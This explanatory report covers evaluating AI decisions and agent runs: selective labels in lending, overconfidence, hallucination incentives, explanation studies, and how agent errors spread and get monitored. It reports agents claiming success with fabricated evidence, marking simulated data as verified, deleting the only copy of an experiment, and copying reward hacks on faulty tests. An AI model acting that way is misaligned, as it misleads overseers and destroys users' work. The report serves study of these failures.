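The earlier costs were $100 for a wrong refusal and $2,100 for a wrong approval. The lender therefore knows that refusing the 50 would have avoided nine defaults and lost the interest from 41 good borrowers, for a net gain of $14,800. The 200 make no difference, because the lender and the software would both refuse them. Approving the 100 would have earned $10,000 if they had all repaid and lost $210,000 if none had. So switching to the software could have gained the lender up to $24,800 or lost it up to $195,200.

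This is a worst-case bound, which assumes nothing about the missing outcomes. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that the width of such a range is proportional to the share of cases that the software would approve but people refused, which is 10% here. An operator can calculate that share before lending any money, and if it is tiny, the missing outcomes hardly matter.

### Ways to fill the gap

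A lender can narrow the range by making an assumption about the people it refused. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how far the default rate of refused applicants can differ from that of approved applicants with the same recorded data. If similar approved applicants defaulted at 5%, the lender might assume that the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted at between 5% and 15%. Switching to the software would then have led to anything from a gain of $13,800 to a loss of $8,200. This range is much narrower, but the lender still can't tell whether switching would have made or lost money, and it can't check the assumption against its own records.

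Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank and found that the choice of assumption made a sizeable difference to who looked like a low-risk borrower. An analysis that ignored the problem also suggested that an existing credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how much refused applicants would have to differ from accepted ones for that gap to disappear, so that people who know the bank can judge whether such a difference is plausible.

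Another remedy uses a lenient decision-maker's records to compare software with a stricter decision-maker. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls this method contraction. Suppose a lender assigns applications to officers at random. A lenient officer approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, and 45 of those borrowers default. A strict officer approves 700 of another 1,000, and 28 default. The software ranks the lenient officer's 900 loans by risk and removes the 200 riskiest. If 25 of those defaulted, 20 defaults remain among 700 loans, compared with the strict officer's 28. The lender knows the outcome of all these loans, and the comparison is fair because applicants were assigned to officers at random.

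Contraction can't recover the outcomes of the 100 people whom even the lenient officer refused, and the software might have ranked some of them among its best 700. It also fails if the lenient officer gets easier cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the conditions under which differences between decision-makers would reveal a system's exact error rate, and calls those conditions overly strong. So the method is better suited to narrowing the range of possible error rates than to giving a single figure.

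The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random and see whether they repay. The German lender Kreditech gave loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). They defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of customers it had accepted in the normal way. Kreditech normally accepted about 69% of applicants. If the 1,967 were a typical mix, those it would have refused defaulted at about 3.2 times the rate of those it would have accepted, since 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 3.2 is about 1.7.

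Random approvals cost money, but often less than the mistake they prevent. Of 10,000 applicants a day, the lender's software would approve 1,000 whom the officers would refuse. Suppose the lender approves 30 of them a day at random for 30 days, and 10% of these 900 borrowers default. The lender loses $108,000 and can estimate with 95% confidence that the default rate is between 8% and 12%, well above the 4.5% at which such loans break even. Approving all 1,000 would have lost $120,000 every day. The results take months to arrive and describe only the applicants of that period.

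Guessing the missing outcomes is also cheaper than buying them, but it helps less. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested both training and evaluation methods on data from a randomised trial that represented all applicants. Training on likely outcomes filled in for refused applicants brought only modest improvements. Using a corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept did more, raising the lender's profit by about 8%.

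Courts and hospitals have less freedom to experiment, because few people would accept a judge releasing dangerous defendants at random or a doctor choosing treatments at random to complete a dataset. In the study of neurological recovery, medical experts instead estimated what would have happened to patients whose outcome nobody saw. The study used these estimates for the uncertain cases and ordinary accuracy measures for the clear ones. The estimates are clinically informed guesses, and the experts may share the beliefs that led to the original treatment decisions.

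### Why confidence can stay high

Because a system's confidence is available immediately, operators often use it to choose which decisions a person should check. Errors made with high confidence then go unchecked.

Many classifiers calculate a score and convert it into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Suppose the lender's software uses only income, and its score is the applicant's income minus $40,000, divided by $20,000. An income of $60,000 gives a score of 1 and a 73% chance of repayment, and $80,000 gives a score of 2 and 88%. Then a partner website starts sending incomes in cents. Someone who earns $30,000 should get 38%, but the software treats the income as $3 million, calculates a score of 148 and gives a probability indistinguishable from 100%. Nobody in the training data earned $3 million, but the software gives this applicant a higher probability than anyone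 in that data because the score keeps rising with income, however far the income is from the training examples.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) was an early large-scale comparison of ways to estimate classifiers' confidence under distribution shift. The test data included artificially corrupted inputs. Confidence that was well calibrated on the original data did not reliably stay so after a shift. Ensembles, which combine the answers of several separately trained models, did comparatively well.

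In the engineering benchmark described earlier, the 95% ranges also became unreliable once cases fell outside the training conditions. Lawal and colleagues found that the methods failed for different reasons.

Decision trees sort cases by thresholds, so every case past the last threshold lands in the same group and gets the same prediction. In one test, researchers trained models on buildings with windows covering up to 25% of a set area and tested them on buildings with 40%. Two tree-based methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they had learned at 25%, when the true average was 25.4. The ranges they predicted for heating load contained the true value for only 2% to 4% of the buildings. These ranges had not widened, so an engineer could not have seen from the output that the buildings were outside the training data.

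Ensembles failed less severely. Their ranges were usually wider where their errors were larger, so an engineer could sensibly have sent the cases with the widest ranges for checking. But the ranges were still too narrow, and contained the true value only 60% of the time instead of the stated 95%. Gaussian processes, which widen their ranges with distance from the training data, can make them too wide. On data from a simulated naval vessel, one version's ranges contained every true value but were twice as wide as the whole span of the data, too wide to help anyone make a decision.

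The air-quality sensor is the most worrying case, because its winter readings looked ordinary. For each input, at most 1.6% of them fell outside the range seen in training. In one run, a Gaussian process's predicted ranges contained the true value for 69% to 74% of the hours in each month from December to March, compared with at least 93% of held-out hours from before December. The drop came with the season, so tests on the earlier hours did not reveal it.

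Poor test design can make a system overconfident even without a shift in the data. Lawal and colleagues used repeated readings from many simulated jet engines. When they let readings from the same engine appear both in training and in the data used to set the prediction ranges, the ranges became 10% to 30% narrower. On new engines, these ranges contained the true value 2 to 6 percentage points less often than ranges set using separate engines, because they reflected the size of the errors on engines already used in training. The lender would make the same mistake if it measured its confidence on repeat customers and then applied it to new ones.

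### Why language models guess

A language model can sound certain without giving a figure for its confidence. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper traces such answers to two stages of training.

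In the first stage of training, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model fitted closely to that text must produce false statements if it can't tell true statements from plausible false ones. Roughly, it produces false statements at least twice as often as it would misclassify statements in a test where half are true and half are false. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This would happen even if every statement in the training text were true.

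That doesn't make errors inevitable, since later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six of the 30 right and scores 76, with 24 confident errors. Developers who pick the model with the higher score pick the one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

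They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question, and to take off t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, each wrong answer costs one point, so the guessing model's score falls to 76 − 24 = 52 while the other stays at 70. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points.

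The arithmetic is sound, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether a model trained under the new scoring would bluff less in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework treats all errors as equally serious. The bigger difficulty is that the rule only helps a model that can estimate *p*. A model that believes it is 95% likely to be right when the true figure is 60% will still answer at a threshold of 90%, and such misjudgements are most likely on unfamiliar questions. Better scoring would remove a reason to bluff without correcting this overconfidence. False claims do more damage when an agent reports that it has finished a task and hasn't.

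### Do explanations help people spot errors?

An operator who doesn't know the true outcome and can't rely on the model's confidence might still catch an error by looking at the reasons for a decision. People can't read these reasons directly from modern models because the calculations involve very large numbers of learned values. Developers therefore add explanations, such as a list of the most important factors or a few sentences of text. These help only if people who see them become better at telling right advice from wrong.

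*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with AI advice that was right 75% of the time, and some also saw a written explanation. Explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, raising the rate from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

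Accuracy still rose, from 62.4% without explanations to 65.4% with them. It equals 0.75 times the rate of following right advice plus 0.25 times the rate of overruling wrong advice. The gain came from people agreeing with the AI more often, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right. People accepted about 60% of the AI's errors with or without explanations, but an operator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that explanations had made them better at checking. Both groups also scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of the advice.

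The experiment also tested a more detailed display, which showed some people the AI's separate judgments of each car from its photographs and from its specifications, alongside its overall advice. These people followed correct advice more often than those without the display (74.7% against 69.8%), but overruled wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). If those rates stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, the display would make people less accurate once the AI was right less than about 55% of the time. A display that helps while a system works well could therefore do harm after a shift that makes the system much less accurate.

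The display cut the rate at which people overruled wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0% when the two judgments agreed, but changed almost nothing when they disagreed. Yet agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the judgments agreed. Both judgments also came from the same model, which may make the same mistake twice.

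Other experiments give some support to each side. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. They switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. So people have some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, but the AI still often misled them. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's decisions, while adding explanations did not improve them further.

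The best case for explanations comes from fact-checking. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, fluent summaries of why a claim was true or false had persuaded people of wrong conclusions. It tested explanations that instead pointed to relevant passages of the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict or degree of certainty. People who saw these did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation. That is an improvement, but it doesn't mean that people caught more errors.

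*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, found no significant difference between the types of explanation in how much participants relied on wrong advice. Participants nevertheless rated the explanations as helpful, and one reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading them. They also reported using the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%) and the explanations could have prevented a mistake.

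Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations failed because they described how the AI had reached its advice and gave no new evidence about the car. An explanation is more likely to work if it points to something a person can check independently. If the lender's software gives a missed payment in March as its reason for refusing an applicant, a clerk can look up the payment, but the clerk has nothing to check if the software gives only payment history as the main factor. Even a checkable explanation can mislead by leaving things out, and *Show me the evidence* warns that selected or out-of-context evidence could be highly persuasive. For example, the clerk may confirm the missed payment without ever learning that the applicant paid the next day.

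## How does an early mistake spread through a long task?

An agent's steps build on one another, so if it misreads a file at step 5, it may spend the next 50 steps acting on the misreading. The lender's decisions are independent, so a wrong refusal in the morning doesn't make the next one more likely.

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and one uncorrected error is enough to make the run fail. It will then succeed at 90% of tasks with 10 steps but only 37% of tasks with 100 steps, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. If the agent repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises to 90%. With an error rate *e* per step, a repair rate *r* and *n* steps, the chance of success is

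(1 − e × (1 − r))^n

| Steps right | Errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99% | half | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 99% | nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | none | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Repairing errors therefore matters as much as avoiding them. The last two rows are the same because repairing nine in ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many.

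### Errors come in clusters

Recorded runs contradict the arithmetic's assumption that errors are independent from one step to the next. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. For the first two fields, they had labels marking each step as right or wrong. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a right step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

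If the software-engineering rates held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. A 28-step run, the average length for software engineering, would have a 43% chance of containing no errors, compared with 25% if the same number of errors occurred at random. Clustering therefore leaves more runs error-free but puts more errors in the others.

These rates don't prove that one error causes the next, because some runs may go badly throughout. Suppose 6% of runs get half their steps wrong, the rest get 1% wrong, and no step influences any other. Across all runs combined, errors would follow 2.5% of right steps and 38% of wrong ones, close to what Rahman and colleagues found. Their better evidence for spreading comes from using a language model to read each run and sort the errors into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new errors fell from 58% in the first third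 of a run to 39% in the last third.

After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. They did so in 72% of software engineering runs and 19% of computer-use runs, and the difference seems to come from the feedback they received. The software agents failed to notice the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often revealed it, and a passing test confirmed the fix. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no such tests to guide them. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

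### From the first error to the first visible sign

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such runs unfold. The researchers tested seven language models, each in three harnesses, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as repairing a repository or configuring a server. After dropping tasks that some combination of model and harness hadn't completed, they had 1,794 runs of 89 tasks, of which 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. A language model drafted notes on each run, and then two people read the whole run and settled every label.

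The researchers marked three points in each failed run. The *decisive error* is the error that determined the failure. The *point of no recovery* is the point after which they saw no recovery. The *first visible sign* is the first output, such as an error message, that reveals the problem. The median positions were about steps 7, 12 and 16, respectively, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

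The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was only one step, even though those medians are five steps apart. (The median of the gaps needn't equal the gap between the medians.) In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, while in 239 runs it was more than ten steps. Even an operator who could step in quickly would have had time to do so in only some runs.

In one run, the agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command meant to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, but the agent took the empty output to mean that the move had worked and started work in the wrong folder. By step 6 it had settled on that folder, and over the next 16 steps it wrote every page of the site there without getting an error message. At step 23 it tried to save its work to the repository, and the system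 reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the error. Many command-line tools print nothing when they succeed, so the agent reasonably guessed that no output meant success, but it never checked.

"No recovery" means that this agent didn't recover in this run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that recovery might still have been possible, so the phrase is stronger than the evidence supports. At step 23, the agent in the example could perhaps have copied the finished pages into the right folder.

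The step numbers also come from older agents. Their models, which include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date mostly from 2025, and the 21 combinations passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. The agents that Rahman and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 pass 81.8% on a single try. A better agent presumably avoids or repairs many of the errors in the older runs, but nobody knows whether its remaining failures begin as early. All the tasks ran in sandboxes, so no error could reach a customer.

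### Why the evidence goes unused

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of information that the agent already had or could easily have checked, 32.8% to missing knowledge or ability, and 9.4% mainly to obstacles in the environment. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption, as in the website run. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement accounted for another 14.9%. Misuse of information was the largest category in all 21 combinations, with a share between 44% and 80%.

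Another agent had to create a shared folder in a protected part of a system. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got a "not found" error. The error meant only that sudo wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It created the folder in the wrong place and then carefully checked that folder's access rules.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them answering research questions. The error that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were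 "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Detection alone didn't help. An agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another try. Four responses removed part of the faulty belief, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that caused the problem, so the agent repeated the same loop with different actions.

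All 95 runs in the sample failed, so it excludes any run in which an agent noticed the evidence and fully repaired its belief. The zero therefore doesn't show that repair never works. Zhao and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it includes successful runs. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones before the point of no recovery.

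They also found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error that the agent later repaired. If all of those errors would have caused the run to fail without repair, the pass rate would have been about 10% instead of 34%. Some of the errors were surely harmless, so repair raised the pass rate by less than that. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

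Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have had the same faulty instructions. In the other four, shared information was already contaminated, and restoring one agent wouldn't correct it. Restoring state can also limit damage, which this report discusses later.

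This judgment is based on reading the records. A language model did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how much people would agree with it. In the runs that already had a human label for where the error entered, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time. An agent's choices also vary from run to run, so a restored agent might find a better plan, and only re-running it can show how often that happens.

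### False reports of success

A run that can no longer succeed usually continues anyway. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after the point of no recovery:

| What the agent mostly did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
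| Ran checks that couldn't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents waste the most effort repairing the wrong problem, but fabrication matters more to anyone who relies on the result. Agents claimed a false success in 26% of the failed runs, or roughly 300, including those where fabrication happened alongside something else. In 84% of these, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication follows failure and doesn't cause it.

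Wang and colleagues seem to disagree, since they trace 25 of their 95 failures to an original fabrication, but they use the word more broadly. They include cases where an agent states a fact it never looked up, or gives a tool a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" instead of a real file name. An agent can make up a fact early and cause a failure, or make up a test result late to cover one up. An operator needs to check for both, the first during the run and the second when the agent reports that it has finished.

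A failed run can look finished even without fabrication. Rahman and colleagues found that in 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use, the last step looked correct on its own, so an operator who read only the end of the record in those runs would have seen nothing wrong.

Sometimes the false report comes from the software around the agents. Wang and colleagues used a plain text search, which doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, to examine 58 runs by one team of agents. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had blocked the agent in charge and ended the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators blamed an agent other than the one in charge for 21 of the 25, most often the one that browsed the web.

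An accurate report of success can also hide damage. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent was building a project when the disk filled up. It deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, and then completed the task and passed. They found 65 unsafe actions in all, none of them necessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible. A keyword search missed 77% of these actions, so an operator would have to read the full record to find the rest. Agents also faked results, most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic test could expose the fakes.

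### Finding the step where a run went wrong

To fix an agent, developers need to know which step went wrong, but reading thousands of records by hand is impractical. Several groups have tested whether language models can find that step.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the errors in 2,790 runs by agents that search the web and write up an answer. They divided each run into stretches with a single purpose, such as checking a source, and labelled a stretch as an error if a mistaken or unsupported judgment in it affected the answer. They didn't count mistakes that the agent had recovered from. Even so, 36.9% of the successful runs contained an error. In those runs, the right answer relied partly on something the agent hadn't established, so the agent might well have been wrong on a similar question. This figure isn't comparable with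 the 71% of successful coding runs that included a repaired error, because it excludes repaired errors.

They then asked language models to find the errors in 1,000 of the runs. Models that were simply asked to read the whole record found the first error in at most 15.7% of runs. A method built for the task lists each claim the agent makes, looks for evidence in the record, and traces which later steps relied on the claim. Its best version found the first error in 24.1% of runs, and in 12% of the hard ones. Rahman and colleagues got similar results with six leading models, none of which found the first error in more than a third of runs.

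*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) reached 52% accuracy on 102 failed coding runs without access to a correct solution, and 65.7% when answers within three steps counted as correct. Its task was easier in some respects. The model received the failing test and its error message, which aren't available in research agents' runs, and the researchers kept only runs with exactly one failing test. Long computer output makes up about three quarters of each record, and their tool hides most of it but lets the model open any part on request.

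*TrajAudit* checked its labels on 30 of the runs by having annotators replace the marked step with a corrected one and letting the agent continue from there. All 30 runs then succeeded, which is good evidence that the marked step was on the path to the failure. But the corrections included things like the right diagnosis of the bug, which might well have led the agent to succeed from several other steps too. *TrajAudit* acknowledges that the result doesn't show the marked step was the only cause.

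Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced judgment with measurement. They rebuilt the exact state of the computer after a given step, let the agent carry on from there many times, and counted the successes. For step *t* this gives

V(t) = the chance of success if the agent continues from step t with its remaining budget of steps

Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time. In one failed run, it still succeeds 60% of the time when it continues after step 8, but only 10% of the time after step 9. Step 9 therefore accounts for 50 of the 60 percentage points lost in that run, however the step looks in the record. Shen and colleagues call this kind of failure a cliff, because a single step accounts for at least half of the loss. If the chance of success instead falls gradually, from 60% to 50% to 40% and so on, they call it erosion.

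They measured such curves for 47 failed runs by one agent on real software bugs, using about 331 continuations per run. Only 17 were cliffs, and 30 were erosion. Rahman and colleagues had read through failed runs and found no single turning point in about 43% of them. This is a problem for any study that names one decisive error per failure, as Zhao and colleagues do for all 1,184 of theirs, because in many runs that label makes a gradual decline look like the result of a single mistake. Zhao and colleagues' median of step 7 is still a fair guide to how early trouble starts, and it roughly agrees with the median decisive step in the re-run experiments, which came 28% of the way through.

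The labels also did poorly when tested. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, then measured the chance of success just before and just after the marked step. At 64 of the 95 steps tested, the chance of success didn't drop. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two newest models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did no better at finding the drop, and there was none at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

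A reader tends to mark an agent's mistake at the later step where the agent states its wrong idea or writes it into the code. This seems to be because the damage often happens before there is anything to see. The largest drop in the agent's chance of success usually came at an ordinary reading step, before it had edited any code. In one run, the agent's search for a file led it to the wrong part of the program, and its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32.

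Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the agent at the best measured point would raise its chance of success on these tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the steps that the language models marked would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because this would also interrupt runs that were going to succeed. They then made 240 real restarts, of which 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. Restarting is therefore more useful than one might expect from the count of 35 runs in 95. But Shen and colleagues chose tasks that the agent solves between two and six times in eight tries, so a second attempt has a reasonable chance. They also needed hundreds of re-runs to find the right moment, which no operator could do while a task is in progress.

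### Can a monitor spot a failing run in time?

A live monitor has to judge a run from its first steps alone. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the opening part of 600 runs, half of which had failed, and asked whether each run had already passed the point of no recovery. The model's alarms were correct 82% of the time (precision), but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point (recall), and only 18.2% when it was given the task's name but not its requirements. It raised the alarm before the point of no recovery in fewer than one in ten failed runs.

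Knowing the requirements helped the monitor most when the error was breaking one of them. Recall for ignored requirements rose from 3% to 22%, but recall for obstacles in the environment rose only from 38% to 42%, because those show up in the agent's behaviour anyway. The 82% wouldn't hold for a more reliable agent. If one run in ten could no longer be saved and the monitor wrongly flagged 3% of the others, which is roughly its false-alarm rate early in successful runs, only about half of its alarms would be right. The sepsis alerts showed the same base-rate effect.

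Other researchers have reported much better live predictions, with AUROC values between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores can come entirely from differences in task difficulty. In its example, an agent tries two bug fixes ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second 90%. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 failure-success pairs. The predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

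In the collections of runs analysed, more than 99.93% of the pairs were of runs on different tasks or by different models. When only attempts by the same model at the same task were compared, monitors reading the early steps scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping doubtful runs early would have saved enough computing to be worthwhile only at a score of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. For some weaker agents the score rose to 0.65 after 20 turns, but that was still too low, and by then the agent had spent much of the money.

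An operator also needs to know why a run is failing, because the remedy depends on the cause. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes a task that is too hard for most models, a model that is too weak, and an attempt that went badly. The remedy is to stop or ask a person if the task is too hard, and to switch to a stronger model if the current one is too weak. Repeating the run is worthwhile only if the attempt went badly.

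They illustrate this with an invented agent that solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. In 100 attempts at each kind, it fails 90 hard tasks and 10 easy ones. A monitor that recognises hard tasks catches 90 of the 100 failures, which looks excellent, but retrying those 90 would solve only nine. Retrying the 10 easy tasks it missed would also solve nine, with a ninth as many retries.

Real monitors behaved much like the invented one. On 3,492 runs by seven recent models, a score based only on how often other models failed a task reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors that read the run. Adding those predictors to what was already known about the task and the model gave no measurable improvement. Yet many bad attempts could be rescued. In a smaller set of repeated runs by two older models, chance variation between attempts accounted for 42% of the differences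 in outcome, and task difficulty for 53%.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 147,002 coding runs to simulate stopping doubtful runs and starting again under a fixed budget. After 20,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process), when most agents had already run some tests, a trained monitor scored 0.50 on attempts at the same task. Letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower cost in 216 of the 224 settings tested. A restart discards everything the agent has learned about the code, and restarting after 20,000 tokens leaves only 55,000 of a 75,000-token budget for the new attempt.

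Most of that loss may come from discarding the agent's work. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, used a small monitor to stop runs that looked likely to fail, then restarted them with the agent's code changes kept. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, even with the monitor set to interrupt about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting without the changes gave 66.8%. Keeping the changes could also preserve a mistake, but on these tasks it helped more than it hurt.

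Checking is easier once a run is over. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on their human-checked labels and had it choose the best of several finished runs of the same task. With five runs per task, the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. On a set of real software bugs the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. The method takes several times as much computing, and it suits only tasks that an agent can attempt repeatedly before anything takes effect, such as writing a bug fix but not sending a customer a refund.

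## How do errors pass between systems and back into their data?

A mistake by one agent damages the agent's later steps in the same run, and it can spread to other agents that read its messages or copy its work. Separate systems can make the same mistake without any contact if their developers built them in similar ways. A system's decisions can also change the records that its developers use to train the next version, which then learns the earlier version's errors.

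### Errors in messages between agents

In a team of agents, one may look up facts, another draw conclusions and a third write the answer. If the first gets a fact wrong, the others may correct it, pass it on or make it worse. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how such errors would affect the final answer, using measurements of each agent. They call their model REPA, for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents.

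Yu and colleagues ran each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model compared the two runs and scored, from 0 to 1, how far each agent's input and output had changed. It gave separate scores for wrong facts, made-up content, unfaithfulness to a source, and irrelevance. From these scores, the researchers estimated how changes in the documents and messages an agent receives combine into a change in its input, and how much of that change reaches its output. REPA then goes through the agents in order, feeding each one's predicted output into the next one's input.

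Suppose a planted error changes a researcher agent's input by 0.5 and the researcher passes on 80% of any change, so its notes change by 0.4. An analyst reads the notes and passes on half of the change, so its report changes by 0.2. A writer also passes on half. If it reads only the analyst's report, the final answer changes by 0.1. If it also reads the researcher's notes, its input changes by 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and the answer changes by 0.3, which is three times as much with the same agents.

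Yu and colleagues tested REPA on new questions with three models from Qwen, a family of open models, in six layouts. They compared the predicted and measured rankings of the test conditions by how strongly a planted error changed the final answer. REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted one and ignores the steps between, averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.25 for the regression. It can therefore help a developer choose the safer of two layouts, but it cannot predict how much damage an error will do.

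Even the 0.84 may be too high. The scoring model received a note about the planted error, with an instruction to ignore it. The same model supplied both the data for fitting REPA and the measurements for testing it, so any bias from the note could make the two agree more than they should.

When every agent that read the shared input received a planted factual error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the others still had the correct information. The drop also depended on the team's layout. Among teams of the same model, accuracy fell from 34% to 28% in the layout with the smallest drop and from 38% to 8% in another.

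### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also copy a bad method. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Passing the faulty test counted as cheating, for example with a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

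When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated without an example. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents who didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

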